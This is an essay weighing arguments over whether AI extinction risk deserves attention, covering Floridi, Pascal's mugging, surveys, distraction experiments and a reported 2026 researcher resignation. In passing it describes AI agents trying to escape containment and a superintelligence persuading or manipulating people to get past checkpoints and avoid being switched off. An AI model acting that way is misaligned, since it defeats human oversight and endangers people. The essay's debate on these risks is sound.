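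An ordinary technology has done something like this to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The change took decades and didn't require tractors to be intelligent or hostile. But people, unlike horses, can vote, own AI companies and tax them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. If employers need people for that, wages will not shrink as they do in the table. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that supervision takes time, and that competition favours companies that use less of it.

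Retired people are perhaps the best counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But they vote in countries that still depend on other citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army.

Countries that depend on oil revenue come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their governments can fund themselves without relying much on their citizens. Many of these governments are autocratic. Norway's is not, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens could decide what to do with the money before the state came to depend on it.

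## Whether the worry deserves attention and whose interests it serves

Floridi used to find belief in the singularity merely funny, but by 2022 he thought it "irresponsibly distracting". Someone could accept that AI might escape control, or slowly take away people's influence, and still agree with him that public alarm about extinction does more harm than good. That alarm might draw attention away from more immediate problems or benefit the companies that build AI.

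### Vampires, asteroids and O-rings

Floridi made his joke about carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires in reply to people at conferences who said that we had better be safe than sorry. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that a terrible enough outcome always justifies precautions. Probability matters as much as severity, and the simplest way to account for both is to multiply them. Among 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A chance of one in a trillion amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, probably fewer than the driving done by people commuting to work on the problem would cause.

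An asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance of a strike in the next century is about one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. Few people laugh at NASA for looking out for asteroids, though it also looks for smaller, more common ones. Floridi's comparison with vampires therefore works only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is closer to that of meeting a vampire than to that of a large asteroid strike.

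Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber O-ring seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, the company's managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers there put the actual risk at about one in 100.

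Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk from AI might be about one in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. To dismiss the danger by that standard, Floridi would have to be as sure of his forecast as you can be that your next flight will land safely, but his forecast about chatbots failed after three years.

Price's standard may be too strict. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution. Any group of experts could then make a catastrophe impossible to dismiss by attaching a large enough number to it. Vincent Müller makes a more modest claim, that a low probability can still justify discussing a danger. This seems hard to deny, since discussion takes little effort and is one way to find out whether the probability really is low.

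### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by deaths can give absurd results when the probability is tiny and the number of deaths is huge. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion trillion people in another universe. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a billion billion. The expected number of deaths is still 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸, or a million, so it seems you should hand over the wallet. If you lower your estimate, he can raise the number of victims.

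Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth betting on. They disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, and others would lower the probability further as the claim gets bigger. Price grants that the objection is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

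The comparison with Pascal's mugging does apply to some arguments about AI. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if humanity survives. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This argument is uncomfortably close to the mugger's because nobody can measure so small a change in risk, and a large enough imagined future could justify almost any project.

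The argument about the 8 billion people alive today is much more ordinary. Homeowners insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and they aren't falling for Pascal's mugging. A chance of around 1% that AI causes extinction would deserve serious attention even without counting future generations, while a chance of one in a trillion would not. The dispute is therefore about the probability, and the vampire joke assumes that it is negligible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such surveys have the weaknesses of other expert forecasts, but that estimate would have to be too high by a factor of billions for the risk to be negligible.

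### Safe water and five tasks

Floridi calls the singularity a "rich-world preoccupation". He points out that in 2019 about 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and 3 billion had nowhere at home to wash their hands properly. He disagrees with Elon Musk and thinks climate change is our biggest existential threat. He also thinks it is immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while these problems persist.

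*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. It argues that talk of existential risk can reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but adds that people shouldn't play down existential risks entirely. The complaint is a good reason to involve more people in deciding what to worry about. It doesn't show that the danger concerns only the rich, because people without safe water would also die in a global catastrophe.

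It is also doubtful that concern about superintelligence holds back work on clean water. In 2016 a World Bank study estimated that safe water and sanitation for everyone would cost about $114 billion a year. Charities have spent perhaps a couple of hundred million dollars a year on the dangers of advanced AI, which would pay for less than a day of that work. Floridi could answer that he means attention rather than money, but he would still need some evidence that people who stopped reading about superintelligence would start thinking about sanitation.

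In place of the apocalypse, he sets five tasks, which he considers equally important:

1. Make AI environmentally friendly, and use it against disasters, disease, war and poverty.
2. Make AI human-friendly, so that it treats people as ends and never merely as means.
3. Make AI's stupidity work for human intelligence, by sharing the benefits of automation and letting society bear the costs to those who lose their jobs.
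4. Make AI's power to predict behaviour serve freedom and autonomy, instead of manipulation.
5. Make AI make us more human.

Few people who fear superintelligence would object to anything on Floridi's list, and nothing on it competes with work on controlling AI. He says that fighting disease and poverty requires "the smartest technologies we can build", which is what the AI companies say they are building. If those technologies might escape control, he has a reason, given his own goals, to find out how to prevent it.

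### What frightening headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

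Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how serious they would be.

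Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how this reading affected their ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few would probably look significant by chance, and the last column corrects for this. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

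| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

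If extinction stories distracted people, these numbers should mostly be negative. Only one is, and that result disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes had no sympathy for the extinction worry, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. This makes it harder to suspect her of wanting to defend that worry.

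But the experiments measured only what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. Years of such stories might have a different effect. The ratings also didn't require people to choose between risks. A reader can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a ministry with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two.

### Budgets and laws

The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. It accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Settling this would require tracing how grant-makers, regulators and parliaments spent their time and money, and comparing that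 with what they would otherwise have done.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and draws the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. They find little support for this. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. ChatGPT's success explains the investment boom more simply than fear does.

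These examples show that politicians can think about more than one kind of harm at a time. They are weaker evidence that talk of extinction causes no distraction at all, because nobody knows how many more bills on present harms California would have passed without it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They are not neutral either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

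Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to doubt that warnings of extinction are much of a distraction. They argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, while people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want action on superintelligence might do better to talk about present harms.

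### Blaming people instead

Floridi also says that the trouble "is always human stupidity or evil nature". Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through a human failing, such as carelessness or malice, and because we already have reason to guard against those, there is little need to study superintelligent machines as well.

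Floridi's critics reply that blaming human stupidity becomes trivial if every mistake counts as a human failing, because then every accident with any technology is one. Engineers also can't learn from it which failings to guard against. OpenAI's poor containment in July 2026 was certainly a human failing, but correcting it required knowing what agents do when they try to get out. Floridi's emphasis on human stupidity therefore gives people more reason to study dangerous machines.

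Another popular argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call "checkpoints for intervention", is that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence before it could kill everyone. They would have to build it, automate the economy it needs, let it near dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by persuasion or manipulation.

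That answer assumes a great deal about what intelligence can achieve. However persuasive a machine is, it can't get a new power station built overnight. But checkpoints, like the off switch, help only if somebody is watching, so they are a strange reason to worry less. People who call for a pause are proposing to use one of these checkpoints.

### Belief as religion

Some critics explain why people believe in the danger instead of arguing about the danger itself. Floridi does this when he writes of "churches" and calls the debate "a digital opiate for the masses". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to share many of these beliefs, gave a more detailed account in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that all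 of these movements look forward to a transformed humanity or a vast future in space, and that the movements inherited some of their ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They place both the people who long for AGI and the people who fear it in this tradition.

Much of this is accurate as history. The communities overlap and read the same books, and some of their donors funded both AI companies and research on AI risk. This history also explains why people in these circles took superintelligence seriously long before there was much evidence for it.

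But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on the belief's origins, that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that companies should therefore build systems with a well-defined purpose. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree.

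### Fear as advertising

The other common explanation is commercial. A 2023 editorial in Nature compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of the debate, because enthusiasts and "doomers" alike proclaim how powerful its products are. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and put its critics in a "sceptics box". The technology critic Paris Marx doubts that companies are the most trustworthy sources on where their technology is heading.

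A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If a roofer told you that your roof was about to collapse, you would inspect it yourself or send someone who doesn't sell roofs. Claims about AI are harder to check than they should be because the companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves, so Bender is right to want more outside experts.

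The theory only partly fits how companies behave, though. Warning that a product could escape human control is an odd way to advertise it, and Swoboda and colleagues note that industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of what they sold. A company that wanted to spread fear would have encouraged employees to report safety risks, but a 2024 whistleblower complaint to American regulators, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite, alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop them from doing so.

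People can also profit from playing down the risks of AI. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, announced that "AGI has arrived" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His post advertises AI better than any warning does. In the same month, the American government won G20 support for guidelines that favour light regulation. Marc Andreessen, who compared AI to a toaster, invests in AI companies. Floridi sat on a Google advisory council about the right to be forgotten, and in 2019 on a short-lived one about advanced technology. He discloses both roles in a footnote. They are no reason to reject his arguments, and the people he criticises should be judged by the same standard.

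### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in public. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*.

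Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low. Coxon's posts had over 125 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how an obscure argument about the odds of doom had become an urgent question for lawmakers and investors.

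The warnings in the posts weren't new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why they caused such a stir when earlier warnings hadn't. Part of the answer, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is that "fear sells" and that the resignation came at a very tense moment. Neither the fame of the posts nor the panic that followed is evidence about the danger.

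Coxon's resignation counts against the marketing theory, at least in his case. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months and would have received his first shares after six. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments adopted his suggested temporary ban on more capable models.

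People who leave AI companies are not always warning about extinction. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week that February. One, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Another, Mrinank Sharma, wrote about several connected crises, only one of which was AI, and planned to study poetry.

The companies also gave something up in 2026. OpenAI paused much of its work and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain as advertising. But the loss was smaller than it first seemed, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later.

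Coxon himself makes a better version of the criticism. He says that people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first. He also thinks people exaggerate the threat from rivals and from China to justify going faster. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The singularity paradox* describes two kinds of employee at these companies, those who think AI will kill us unless they are involved and those who think their involvement is why it will save us. Both kinds keep working there. A sincere fear of AI can therefore serve a company's interests very well, as long as it leads people to build the AI they fear.

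### What insiders know

Sincere people can still be wrong, and Coxon and Hubinger are experts on training AI, not on how species die out. Talking Points Memo compares their percentages to late-night dormitory talk and to the business plans that venture capitalists fund in the hope that one succeeds. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy also seldom apply for jobs at companies trying to build it, so a poll of the staff would exaggerate the danger even if everyone answered honestly.

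But Talking Points Memo also warns critics against assuming that the insiders are just trying to scare us. It quotes Gary Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds his first-hand account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that the worst current models could do is perhaps hack into something and cause a lot of damage.

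An estimate of the risk of extinction combines several judgements, and insiders know more about some of these than about the rest. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who trains models knows a good deal about how fast they are improving and how well people can control them. The third figure depends on biology, warfare and how many people live on remote islands, and the RAND study suggests that it should be much lower. If it is 5%, the total falls to 1%, which is still 80 million expected deaths.
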